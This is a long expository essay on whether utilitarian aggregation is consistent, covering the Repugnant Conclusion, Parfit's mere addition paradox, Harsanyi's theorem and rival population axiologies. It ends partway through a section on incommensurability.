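# Is Utilitarian Aggregation Consistent? Moral Paradoxes and Kant's Antinomies

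## What utilitarian aggregation is and how it leads to paradox

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the value of an outcome depends on the welfare of everyone in it. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classic form in Britain in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Most versions combine a claim about conduct (people ought to produce the best outcome they can) with a claim about value (which outcomes are better than others). Utilitarian aggregation is part of the claim about value, and ranks outcomes by combining everyone's welfare into one quantity, in the standard case by adding it.

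Adding up welfare is least contentious when the same people will exist whatever anyone does. But many choices affect how many people ever live. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves mentions having another child, funding condom distribution, and fighting climate change that would reduce the number of people the Earth can support. When the number of people can vary, adding up welfare starts to conflict with judgements that look undeniable.

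### Welfare levels and three rules

A welfare level is a number representing how good a life is, as a whole, for the person living it. Zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth not living. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain affect welfare, so they assign zero to a life containing neither. Someone who thinks a good life also needs things like friendship or knowledge may set zero elsewhere. Arrhenius (2000) argues in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that the paradoxes do not depend on exactly where zero is set.

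Adding up people's welfare relies on the strong assumption that we can compare one person's welfare with another's and say how much bigger one gain is than another. Sidgwick admitted this in *Methods of Ethics*, writing that it would be "a mathematical absurdity" to maximise a sum of things with no common measure.

A population axiology is a ranking of populations by how good they are, including populations of different sizes. "Population" here usually means everyone who ever lives. Philosophers hold fixed anything else that might matter, such as justice or desert, so that only the number of people and their welfare levels differ. They usually want the ranking to be transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y, it is also better than everything that Y is better than. They also usually want it to be complete, meaning that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good.

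Let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ be the welfare levels of the n people in a population. Three simple rules each give the population a value V, and under each rule a population with a higher V is better.

- Total rule: V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- Average rule: V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n
- Critical-level rule: V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where c is a fixed positive number

The total rule is total utilitarianism, the view that the better population is the one with the larger sum of welfare. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the critical-level rule, under which a new life raises V only if its welfare is above c. A life with welfare between zero and c lowers V even though it is worth living for the person who lives it. When c is zero, the critical-level rule is the same as the total rule.

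The three rules can rank two populations differently only if the populations differ in size. If both have n people, dividing both sums by n, or subtracting n × c from both, does not change which is larger.

### What "consistent" can mean

The question of whether utilitarian aggregation is consistent can mean whether it implies both a claim and its denial, whether it agrees with our considered judgements (the moral beliefs that survive careful reflection), or whether it ranks every pair of outcomes. A theory can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, and the later sections use all three.

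For finite populations, all three rules are free of contradiction and leave no gaps. Each rule assigns every population a single number and ranks populations by those numbers, so any two populations can be compared, the ranking is transitive, and no population is both better and worse than another. (This may fail for infinite populations, since the sum may not exist.) Any conflict in the cases below is therefore between a rule and our judgements, or among the judgements themselves.

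### The Repugnant Conclusion

Sidgwick, whose book first appeared in 1874, argued that when a growing population lowers average happiness, a utilitarian should weigh the happiness of the extra people against the loss to everyone else. Under the total rule, population should then grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, which may be well past the point where the average is greatest. He thought that many utilitarians had overlooked this, and he granted that it had "a certain air of absurdity" for common sense. But he found the absurdity in the show of exactness in a calculation that nobody could really carry out, and he did not ask what sort of world the calculation might favour.

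In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a population of ten billion or more people who all live very well. He pointed out that, under the total rule, some much larger population must be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He named this the Repugnant Conclusion. He pictured the lives in the larger population as drab, with very little happiness in each, and compared their total happiness to milk, since the greatest quantity might be in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each.

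Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. At level 1, any population of more than a trillion people has a larger total. At level 0.01, it takes more than a hundred trillion people. At any level above zero, a large enough population exceeds any given total.

Parfit thought the reply that nobody will ever face such a choice missed the point. He contrasted the case with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that the sum of welfare is greatest when the monster has everything. The monster would need a life millions of times better than any we know, and perhaps we cannot imagine that. But we can imagine a life barely worth living, and a very large number of such lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* observes that the problem arises not only for utilitarianism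 but for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

### The mere addition paradox

Most people would drop the total rule if it were the only argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. More troublingly, Parfit found that much the same conclusion follows without the rule, from premises that many opponents of utilitarianism also believe. The table sets out a small version of the argument, with a critical level of 10 in the last column.

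| Population | Who is in it | Total | Average | Critical-level value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 100, and 1,000 more people at 1 | 2,000 | 1.98 | −8,100 |
| Z | the same 1,010 people, all at 2 | 2,020 | 2 | −8,080 |

The original ten people are equally well off in A and A+. The thousand newcomers in A+ have lives worth living, take nothing from anyone, and suffer no injustice; Parfit supposed that the two groups do not know of each other. He called adding such people "mere addition". It is hard to believe that it would have been better if the newcomers had never lived, so A+ is not worse than A.

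A+ and Z contain the same people, but in Z total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equally well off. Z is therefore better than A+ by a principle Greaves calls Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, which says that a population with perfect equality and a higher total is better than another of the same size. Denying the principle would mean holding that inequality is good in itself, and good enough to make up for a loss of welfare.

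If every two outcomes are comparable (completeness), an outcome that is not worse than A is at least as good as A. Z is better than such an outcome, so by transitivity Z is better than A. The argument works for any starting population and any final level above zero, provided that enough people are added. Here, adding more than 980 people is enough.

Most people judge, on reflection, that Z is worse than A. They now hold three beliefs that cannot all be true: A+ is not worse than A, Z is better than A+, and Z is worse than A. Parfit stressed that this is not an ordinary conflict of values, in which a person has to balance considerations such as equality and total welfare. Each of the three beliefs is a judgement made after weighing such considerations. The case can be compared to Kant's antinomies, pairs of opposed claims that each seem provable, although Kant believed that he had resolved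 his.

Completeness is an obvious candidate for the weakest premise. Parfit's example is a literary prize with a novelist and two poets on the shortlist. The judges may think that neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other, and that the second poet is slightly better than the first, but still not think the second poet better than the novelist. If populations are like that, A+ can be not worse than A without being at least as good as A, and the proof that Z is better than A fails. A weaker form of the paradox remains. If A were better than Z, it would also be better than A+, by transitivity, since Z is better than A+. But the first step was that A+ is not worse than A. Z is therefore at least not worse than A, and most people think it is worse.

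Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes even this gap by making the original people gain as well. If the ten people in A+ are at 101 instead of 100, its total is 2,010, still below Z's 2,020, so Z remains better. But the step from A to A+ is no longer a mere addition, because everyone in A is better off and a thousand more people have lives worth living. It is very natural to say that this change makes things outright better, and in that case Z is better than A whether or not all outcomes are comparable.

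The first step can also be questioned. An egalitarian may object that A+ contains inequality that A does not. Parfit answered that inequality is bad when some existing people fare worse than others, but that the outcome would not be better if the worse-off had never existed. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (Arrhenius 2021) reports that Parfit himself privately doubted additions in which the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else, and a gap between 100 and 1 is surely such a case. Another objection is that the newcomers do leave the original ten worse off once A+ turns into Z. Parfit replied by supposing that A+ was the state of the world in some past century and never turned into anything else. We can still ask whether it was bad that the worse-off group lived, and whether a change to Z would have been an improvement.

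The step from A+ to Z is less plausible with these numbers than as a general principle, because ten people lose 98 units each so that a thousand can gain one unit each. Someone might accept a modest levelling but reject this one. However, the argument can reach Z through smaller steps. In Parfit's version, the extra group is as large as the original one, each levelling is moderate, and the worse-off gain more per head than the better-off lose. The steps then repeat down the alphabet from A to Z. Arrhenius shows that an even weaker premise is enough: a slight loss to one of the best-off people is worth it if some number of the worst-off, possibly a very large number, each gain at least as much as that person loses. Almost no one would reject this premise in practice.

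The remaining assumption is transitivity, which a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have questioned. Huemer defends it with the familiar argument that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, end up with what they started with, and be ready to pay again.

Total utilitarians accept both steps, because the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000 to 2,020, and they accept that Z is better than A. Their view is consistent, but it requires them to reject the considered judgement that Z is not better than A, which many people hold very firmly.

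### What the other rules cost

The average rule and the critical-level rule both rank A above Z, as the table shows, and both do so by ranking the first step as a change for the worse. They rank it that way even in Huemer's version, where the original ten gain, because the average still falls from 100 to 1.99 and the critical-level value from 900 to −8,090.

The average rule also has a worse implication. Suppose there are again 10 people at 100, and the only options are to add one person at −50, whose life is worth not living, or ten people at 50, whose lives are well worth living. Adding the one miserable person gives an average of 86.4, while adding the ten happy people gives 75, so the average rule ranks adding the miserable person higher. Arrhenius named this result the Sadistic Conclusion: adding some people with bad lives can be better than adding more people with good lives.

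Parfit had other objections to the average rule. If ten people live in torment at −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average to −95, so the rule counts the extra suffering as an improvement. The rule also makes the value of a new child depend on how well everyone else has ever lived. If the ancient Egyptians had splendid lives, a birth today is more likely to lower the average, but Parfit thought that research in Egyptology clearly cannot bear on whether to have children.

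The critical-level rule avoids those two objections, because each life counts for the same amount whoever else exists, but it still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 10, one person at −50 counts for −60, while a hundred people at 5, all with lives worth living, count for 100 × (5 − 10) = −500. Under this rule, it is therefore better to add the one wretched life. The same problem arises when comparing whole worlds. Ten people at −100 count for −1,100, while 221 people at 5 count for −1,105, so the world in which everyone is glad to be alive is slightly worse than the world in which everyone is in agony. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name "Sadistic" unfair, since people who hold the view would regret the existence of the suffering people, but he could not see how the view could be true.

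A critical level still allows a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, at a higher level of welfare. With c = 10, each life at 11 counts for 1, so 901 people at 11 outrank ten people at 100, who count for 900. Whether that is repugnant depends on what life at 11 is like. A defender can raise c until lives just above it are plainly good, but then more lives worth living fall below c and lower the world's total value, which makes the Sadistic Conclusion harder to accept. Greaves describes this as a dilemma for the view, and no choice of c avoids both problems.

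A more sophisticated formula might do better than these three crude rules, but Arrhenius's impossibility theorem shows that no ranking based on welfare can meet all of a short list of plausible requirements.

Philosophers have responded in four ways. Some continue to sum welfare, accept that Z is better than A, and distrust the intuition that it is not. Others look for a new theory of how welfare counts, such as one on which no number of drab lives can outweigh enough excellent ones. A third group accepts the conflicting judgements and concludes that morality contains contradictions that no further argument will remove. A fourth group denies that ethical truth can be expressed as a formula, and so expects every formula to fail.

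## The case for keeping the sum and accepting its conclusions

Total utilitarians resolve the mere addition paradox by giving up the belief that Z is worse than A. Any transitive ranking has to reject one of the paradox's three beliefs, so they see the paradox as evidence that an intuition is wrong, not as a special weakness of their theory. But to persuade anyone else, they need a reason to add up welfare that does not depend on cases about population, and a reason to distrust the intuition about Z more than the others.

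### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians did little to justify adding up people's welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify it, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think that Mill and Sidgwick took it for granted. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it that starts from choice under risk.

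A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, requires a ranking of prospects to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness and transitivity, both as defined earlier.
- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q, and some other gamble between them is worse than Q.

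Anyone with such a ranking can assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A person's scale can run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An outcome in between has utility p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and probability 1 − p of the worst.

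Now take a fixed, finite group of people. Suppose that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms, and so does the ranking by how good they are overall. Suppose also that the Pareto principle holds for prospects: if a prospect is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Then, for some positive weights a₁ … aₙ and a constant b, overall value is

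U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ … uₙ are the individual utilities. Harsanyi's original condition was weaker, requiring only that prospects equally good for everyone be equally good overall. Mongin (1994) gives the same formula for that version, but without the stronger condition some weights could be zero or negative. Harsanyi also wrote about what people prefer, whereas Greaves, like Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, writes about what is good for them.

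The proof for two people, Ann and Bob, is short and follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Let (a, b) be the outcome in which Ann has utility a and Bob has utility b, and let the overall scale be set so that U(0, 0) = 0 and U(1, 1) = 1.

1. Compare two prospects that depend on a fair coin. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 in both. By Pareto the prospects are equally good, so ½U(a, b) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b), and therefore U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).
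2. Because of how we built Ann's scale, utility a for certain is exactly as good for her as a chance a of utility 1 and otherwise 0. Bob has 0 either way. By Pareto, then, U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). In the same way, U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1).
3. Putting these together, U(a, b) = a × U(1, 0) + b × U(0, 1), a weighted sum.

The additive form comes from probability, since an expected value is already a sum, and the Pareto principle extends that sum from chances to people. The proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 but did not state it explicitly until 1992. Equal weights require a further principle, that swapping two people's welfare levels leaves an outcome equally good. This principle makes sense only if we can compare welfare between people.

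### The coin flip

With equal weights, the theorem ranks these three options as equally good.

| Option | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Expected utility: Ann, Bob | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Coin | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Many people would not be indifferent between Coin and Fixed. The economist Peter Diamond argued for Coin in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Both options end with one person at 1 and the other at 0, but Coin seems fairer because it gives Bob a chance and Fixed gives him none. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, however, the Independence axiom implies that Coin and Fixed are too, because replacing one outcome with the other on tails turns Fixed into Coin without changing the gamble's value.

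Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended the closely related sure-thing principle, calling it one of the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements" for serious policy decisions. If the coin lands heads, Coin gives exactly what Fixed gives. If it lands tails, Coin gives something just as good. It is hard to see how Coin can be better overall if it does better in neither case. Diamond's planner also faces a practical problem. Once the coin has landed heads, she must again choose between giving Ann the benefit and flipping a coin, and if flipping was better before, it should be better now. She can answer that Bob has already had his chance, but then she is counting the history of the decision as part of the outcome's value.

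A utilitarian can count fairness too. If losing a fair draw is better for Bob than being passed over, then (1, 0) after a coin flip is not the same outcome as (1, 0) by decree, and Independence does not require them to be equally good. But if any difference in history can make two outcomes different, Independence rules out almost nothing. I think defenders of the sum do better to treat fairness as a separate value, which population axiologists hold fixed along with justice and desert.

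An egalitarian might instead prefer Split to Coin, because Coin is certain to leave one person with everything and the other with nothing. This conflicts with the Pareto principle for prospects, since each person does equally well in expectation under both. An egalitarian who really cares about the difference should also prefer 0.49 each for certain to Coin, although Coin is the better prospect for both Ann and Bob. Greaves lists several philosophers and economists who reject the Pareto principle for prospects, some for egalitarian reasons.

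Disagreement about probabilities causes more difficulty. Suppose Ann and Bob bet on a race, with the winner gaining 2 units of utility and the loser losing 3. If each is 90 per cent sure of winning, each expects to gain 1.5, so the Pareto principle favours the bet, yet total utility falls by 1 whoever wins. Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend well to Savage's version of decision theory, in which each person has their own probabilities. The problem is smaller if the rankings concern what is good for people, judged by one set of probabilities, rather than what they prefer.

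Harsanyi also endorsed a theorem that the economist Marcus Fleming had proved in 1952, which does not involve risk. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's welfare is irrelevant to which outcome is better. Given at least three people and some technical assumptions, we can take a small gain for Ann as a unit, find the gains for everyone else that are worth exactly as much, and compare outcomes by counting units. Diamond's objection does not apply to this argument. Egalitarians will reject the premise, because they may think it matters whether a gain to Bob closes a gap between him and a third person.

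### What the numbers measure

Harsanyi's formula adds up utilities, which are numbers derived from rankings of gambles, but utilitarians want to add up welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not connected the two. *Lessons from economics* describes this confusion more generally, noting that economists sometimes use "utility" for a person's welfare and sometimes for a number that represents the person's preferences.

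In the coin flip example, suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their welfare, as it might be for someone cautious about gambling with their own welfare. A utility of 0.5 then corresponds to a welfare of 0.25, so total welfare is 0.5 in Split and 1 in Coin. By the theorem, the two are still equally good. Someone who adds up welfare ranks Coin higher, which violates the Pareto principle because Coin is no better for either person. With a utility function of this shape, Harsanyi's premises support prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is.

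Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede Sen's point and try to fill the gap with Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. They admit that this looks implausible at first, since it makes an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it as good as keeping what you have. They defend it indirectly, arguing that if swapping people's positions makes no difference, everyone's utility must depend on welfare in the same way. There is then one correct attitude to risk for everyone, and they choose neutrality because it is the only symmetrical one. This is a fairly weak reason, because moderate caution is at least as natural a choice.

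Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, talk of one gain in welfare being twice another was indeterminate. Similarly, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Ranking gambles gives "twice the gain" a definite meaning, and on that meaning Harsanyi's conclusion is utilitarianism. She considers the dispute over this conclusion a minor one about words.

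Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) begin instead with an observer who is already a utilitarian and whose ranking meets the expected-utility and Pareto conditions. They show that the utilities she adds must be the ones that represent people's rankings of gambles, and that any other observer who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of the same utilities. But if people are cautious about risks to their welfare, an observer who adds up welfare violates the Pareto condition, as the coin flip showed.

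Greaves's reply seems to me the strongest, but it has a drawback. We can also measure welfare in other ways, such as asking how many years in one condition are worth one year in another, or ranking changes directly by how much good they do. If nothing makes the gamble method the right one, then the difference between utilitarianism and prioritarianism is partly a matter of convention. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the question is "not whether to add up, but what to add up".

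### From a fixed population to a changing one

Harsanyi's theorem covers only a fixed population. The total, average and critical-level rules rank populations of the same size identically, so the theorem supports all three equally and cannot by itself support the Repugnant Conclusion. Harsanyi thought there were arguments for using the average.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends the approach to populations that vary. One premise is that a prospect is better overall if it turns out better in every possible case. Another is that a prospect is better for a person if it gives them a better chance of reaching each level of welfare. The latter applies only to people who are certain to exist, so it never compares existing with not existing. Together with some further axioms, these premises imply total utilitarianism, and therefore the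 Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises or axioms, and the further axioms are the most natural candidates.

Huemer argues directly for the Repugnant Conclusion, which he calls "one of the few genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics". He strengthens the mere addition argument and offers several others.

One argument concerns how people think about those who do not yet exist. Jon and Mary are considering a third child, who would have a good life but make the two of them slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to. They have the child anyway, Sally, and twenty years later the friend says in front of her that it would have been better if she had never been born. The advice sounds reasonable and the later remark sounds offensive, although both make the same claim. Huemer thinks the later reaction is correct, and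 that the earlier one neglects Sally because she is not there to sympathise with. If her birth was good despite making Jon and Mary slightly worse off, many more such births could be good too, even as average welfare falls. I doubt that the example proves this much. The remark may offend because it is cruel to say it to Sally, whether or not it is true.

A simpler argument is that lives worth living are good, and that more of a good thing is better. One objection is that extra lives might matter less and less as the population grows, as extra money matters less to a millionaire. Huemer answers that money has diminishing value because it buys less and less welfare, and welfare cannot become less useful for producing itself. He also thinks the objection has an unacceptable consequence. Most people agree that each additional miserable life is as bad as the one before. If good lives could never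 add more than, say, a billion units of value in total, then a world with one person at −10 for every million at +10 would be worse than an empty one once it had more than a hundred million miserable people. This would be so even though it contained over a hundred trillion happy people and the proportions were the same as in smaller worlds.

Huemer also argues for transitivity. Suppose A is better than B, B better than C, C better than D, and D better than A, and none affects the value of the others. Then A and C together are better than B and D together, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But B and D together are also better than A and C together, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Anyone who accepts the cycle must therefore say that each pair is better than the other.

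### The separateness of persons

Another of Huemer's arguments compares three ways of distributing a benefit. In the first, Sue has welfare of 20 for five minutes. In the second, she has 10 for ten minutes, which seems just as good if the only difference is whether she enjoys two things at once or one after the other. In the third, she has 10 for five minutes and then stops existing, and Mary, who is just like her, appears and has 10 for the next five minutes. Huemer argues that the second and third are equally good, because the last five minutes contain the same enjoyment whoever has it. It follows that doubling the number of people can make up for halving their welfare, and repeating this step leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

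The philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of move in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is rational for one person to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets the gain. Rawls argued that classical utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's losses and gains fell within a single life, and so ignores the separateness of persons. Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism looks especially vulnerable to this charge. There, an impartial observer ranks societies by asking which she would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them, which turns a conflict between people into a gamble for one person.

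The 1955 theorem derives the sum without treating society as one big person. It starts from a separate ranking for each person and gives no weight to any interests of a group or state beyond those of its members, a position Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call "ethical individualism". But the sum still allows enough small gains to many people to outweigh a great loss to one, which Rawls found unacceptable.

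Utilitarians can also object that a rule that ranks outcomes only by how the worst-off person fares would favor raising that person from 1 to 1.01 over raising a million others from 50 to 100. Rawls meant his own principle for the basic institutions of a society, so he did not set out to judge such cases, but anyone who refuses to add across people should explain when the number of people affected matters. Parfit answered Rawls differently in *Reasons and Persons*, arguing that what makes someone the same person over time is less deep than we usually think, so the boundary between lives should matter less too.

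The objection is also weaker against a claim about value alone. If A and Z contain entirely different people, nobody in A loses anything when Z exists instead, so there is no sacrifice to justify. Someone could hold that it is wrong to impose large losses on some people for small gains to others and still think that Z is better than A.

### Why intuitions about huge numbers may mislead

All these arguments conflict with the strong intuition that Z is worse than A. Huemer thinks we should give up an intuition when it conflicts with firmer ones, when we can explain how it might arise by mistake, when several independent arguments count against it, when little else supports it, and when the opposite view has a simple explanation. He believes the intuition about Z meets all of these conditions, and he offers four explanations of how it might go wrong.

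We may be asking ourselves which world we would rather live in, which takes account of how well off we would be but ignores how many other people would get to live. We may also be unable to feel the difference between very large numbers, a worry that Huemer takes from the philosopher John Broome. Imagining a billion years of some pleasure feels much like imagining a million years of it, although a billion years is a thousand times longer. Z is supposed to be better because of its size, which we fail to grasp when we imagine it.

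We are also bad at seeing how small amounts add up. In a 1978 study that Huemer cites, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found people more willing to wear a seatbelt after hearing the risk of injury over a lifetime instead of the risk per trip. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, a life barely worth living is hard to picture. We can easily mistake a life at 2 for a life at −1, and a world full of lives at −1 really would be terrible.

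The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2002, pushed this last point further. He suggested that privileged people in prosperous societies typically have lives barely worth living. If he is right, Z is something like the world many readers already live in, rather than a world of misery. Huemer notes that some people find this much more plausible than others do.

Tännsjö also proposed a comparison that takes account of how many people live in each world. It asks whether you would rather have a small chance of living in A, and otherwise cease to exist, or live in Z for certain, rather than simply whether you would prefer to live in A or in Z. In Huemer's version, A has a million people at 100 and Z has a hundred million people at 3, so the fair comparison is between a 1 per cent chance of a life at 100 and the certainty of a life at 3. Many people would take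 the certain life. The test assumes that we can judge how good a population is by ranking gambles, so anyone who rejects Harsanyi's approach will probably reject the test too.

I think these explanations give us reason to put less weight on the intuition, but they do not show that it is false. The paper example works because everyone agrees that thicknesses add up, and we can check our guess by multiplying. The dispute is about whether the value of lives adds up in the same way. Someone who thinks that no number of drab lives could be worth one excellent life may hold this as a principle, without relying on picturing the number. And if we cannot trust our reactions to populations of a hundred million, we should also be a little less sure that A+ is better than A, since A+ includes 99 million people with lives at level 1.

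Huemer argues that accepting the conclusion would have little effect on policy. If crowding eventually lowers everyone's welfare, total welfare is usually greatest at a moderate population with good lives, well below the size at which people would barely get by.

### Whether rival theories avoid it

Even if the intuition about Z is sound, it counts against total utilitarianism only if some other theory is consistent with it. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson 2021) argues that no plausible theory is. The usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion compares A and Z as if nobody else had ever lived. But every real choice is about what to add to a world where other people live or have lived, and Spears and Budolfson see no reason why those unaffected people should make a repugnant choice less repugnant.

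Once we include those people, the average rule also sometimes prefers huge numbers of drab lives. Suppose ten people already exist at −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or ten thousand people at 0.000001. The average would be −0.5 with the ten good lives and about −0.01 with the ten thousand drab ones, so the average rule prefers the drab ones. The total rule prefers the ten good lives unless there are more than ninety million drab ones. The critical-level rule has a different problem. With a critical level of 10, a hundred people at 5 count for −500 and ten people at 1 count for −90, so it prefers fewer people with worse lives.

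Spears and Budolfson prove a general result about rankings that are complete, transitive and indifferent to who has which welfare level. Suppose such a ranking also implies that the fate of a small group makes less and less difference as the rest of the population grows, and that it treats perfectly equal populations sensibly, for example by always preferring one where everyone has a life worth living to one where nobody does. Then in some cases it ranks adding many terrible lives and a huge number of lives barely worth living above adding many excellent lives. A further result covers critical-level rules and rules that favour the worst-off, if we also count cases in which a great many existing people each gain a tiny amount.

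They conclude that repugnance cannot be a reason to choose one theory over another. But the total rule implies the Repugnant Conclusion no matter who else exists, whereas the average rule implies it only when certain other people exist, in this example ten people living in misery. An opponent can reasonably say that a theory with strange implications in some worlds is better than one with strange implications in every world. The proof shows that every theory has some repugnant implication, but not that these implications are equally bad.

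*Does the Repugnant Conclusion have important implications for axiology* applies the same reasoning to the impossibility theorems, and argues that they are wrong to assume that an acceptable theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding it. Some of them think the conclusion is true, others are unsure, and others doubt that it makes sense. The signatories include Tännsjö, Broome, Greaves, Spears and Budolfson, but also Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, who had designed a rule that avoids the conclusion as Parfit stated it. A joint statement is not an argument, but it does show that many specialists, including some who would rather avoid the conclusion, no longer think it disqualifies a theory.

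The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, objects to adding up bliss and suffering even within a single life. If enough bliss can make up for unbearable suffering, then the lives barely worth living in Z could all be "rollercoaster lives" instead of drab ones, each containing unbearable suffering and slightly more than enough bliss to balance it, and the total would be the same. Rawls's objection does not apply here, because the same person suffers and gets the bliss. A total utilitarian can reply that a welfare level already takes the suffering into account, so if no amount of bliss could make such a life worth living, its level is below zero and a world full of such lives has a negative total. Whether such a life can ever be worth living remains in dispute, and adding up welfare across people does not settle it.

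## The case for a new theory of how welfare counts

People who want to replace the total rule start from the same paradox as its defenders, but they keep the belief that Z is worse than A. They conclude that if adding up welfare leads to Z, we must be adding it wrongly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called the replacement he was looking for "Theory X". He wanted it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, solve the mere addition paradox, and explain what is wrong with a choice that leaves future people badly off when those people would not have existed had we chosen differently. He admitted that he had not found it. On 1 January 2017, the day before he died, he submitted a paper on future people that he still considered unfinished.

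The total rule assumes that one number can measure how good a life is, that "better than" is transitive, that everyone who might exist counts, and that enough small benefits always outweigh a large one. Philosophers have tried giving up each of these assumptions. A less drastic approach is to keep one number for each life and combine the numbers differently.

### Writing a better formula

Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a formula that does what the title promises. In its simplest form, the value of a population is

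V = f(w₁ + … + wₙ) + (w₁ × … × wₙ)^(1/n),

where f rises with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The other term is the geometric mean, in which a negative welfare level counts as zero. One person at or below zero therefore reduces that whole term to zero, however well everyone else is doing.

The table applies the formula to the mere addition paradox, with f = 10 × s / (s + 1,000) for a positive total s, so the ceiling is 10.

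| Population | Total welfare | Total after the ceiling | Geometric mean | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 100 | 105.0 |
| A+: the same 10, and 1,000 more at 1 | 2,000 | 6.7 | 1.05 | 7.7 |
| Z: all 1,010 at 2 | 2,020 | 6.7 | 2 | 8.7 |

A population at level 2 scores less than 12 whatever its size, so it can never overtake A. The formula also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding people with good lives always gives a higher score than adding people with bad ones, and bad lives reduce the geometric mean to zero. It treats everyone alike, and moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers the score.

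The drawback is that A+ ranks far below A, and much stranger results follow. A galactic utopia with trillions of people at 100 scores almost 110, but adding one person at exactly zero lowers its score to below 10. Ten people at level 11 score almost 12, so they now outrank the utopia. Sakamoto finds this fragility unacceptable.

The Repugnant Conclusion is also hard to avoid. Suppose better lives for everyone else can always make up for adding one person at zero. A rule that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion never prefers adding lives just below zero to adding lives just above it. If tiny changes in welfare also cannot abruptly change the ranking, adding one life at exactly zero is as good as adding a million. We can then take any happy population, add one life at zero, and raise everyone else's welfare until the result is at least as good as before. Adding a million more lives at zero makes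 no difference. Sharing the welfare equally does not make things worse, and a tiny gain for everyone then makes them better. This gives an enormous population with lives barely above zero that is better than the happy one we started with.

The proof doesn't apply if the ranking is allowed to jump, but Sakamoto's example of such a rule compares bad lives before good ones, so a single slightly bad life outweighs any amount of happiness. Sakamoto concludes that nobody has found an acceptable Theory X. The most promising rules either count each life independently of the others and imply some version of the Repugnant Conclusion, or drop that independence.

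### Welfare of different kinds

Another option is to say that some populations are only imprecisely comparable, like the novelist and the poet on Parfit's shortlist. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, discusses a version by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who replaced their single critical level with a range. One population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every critical level in the range.

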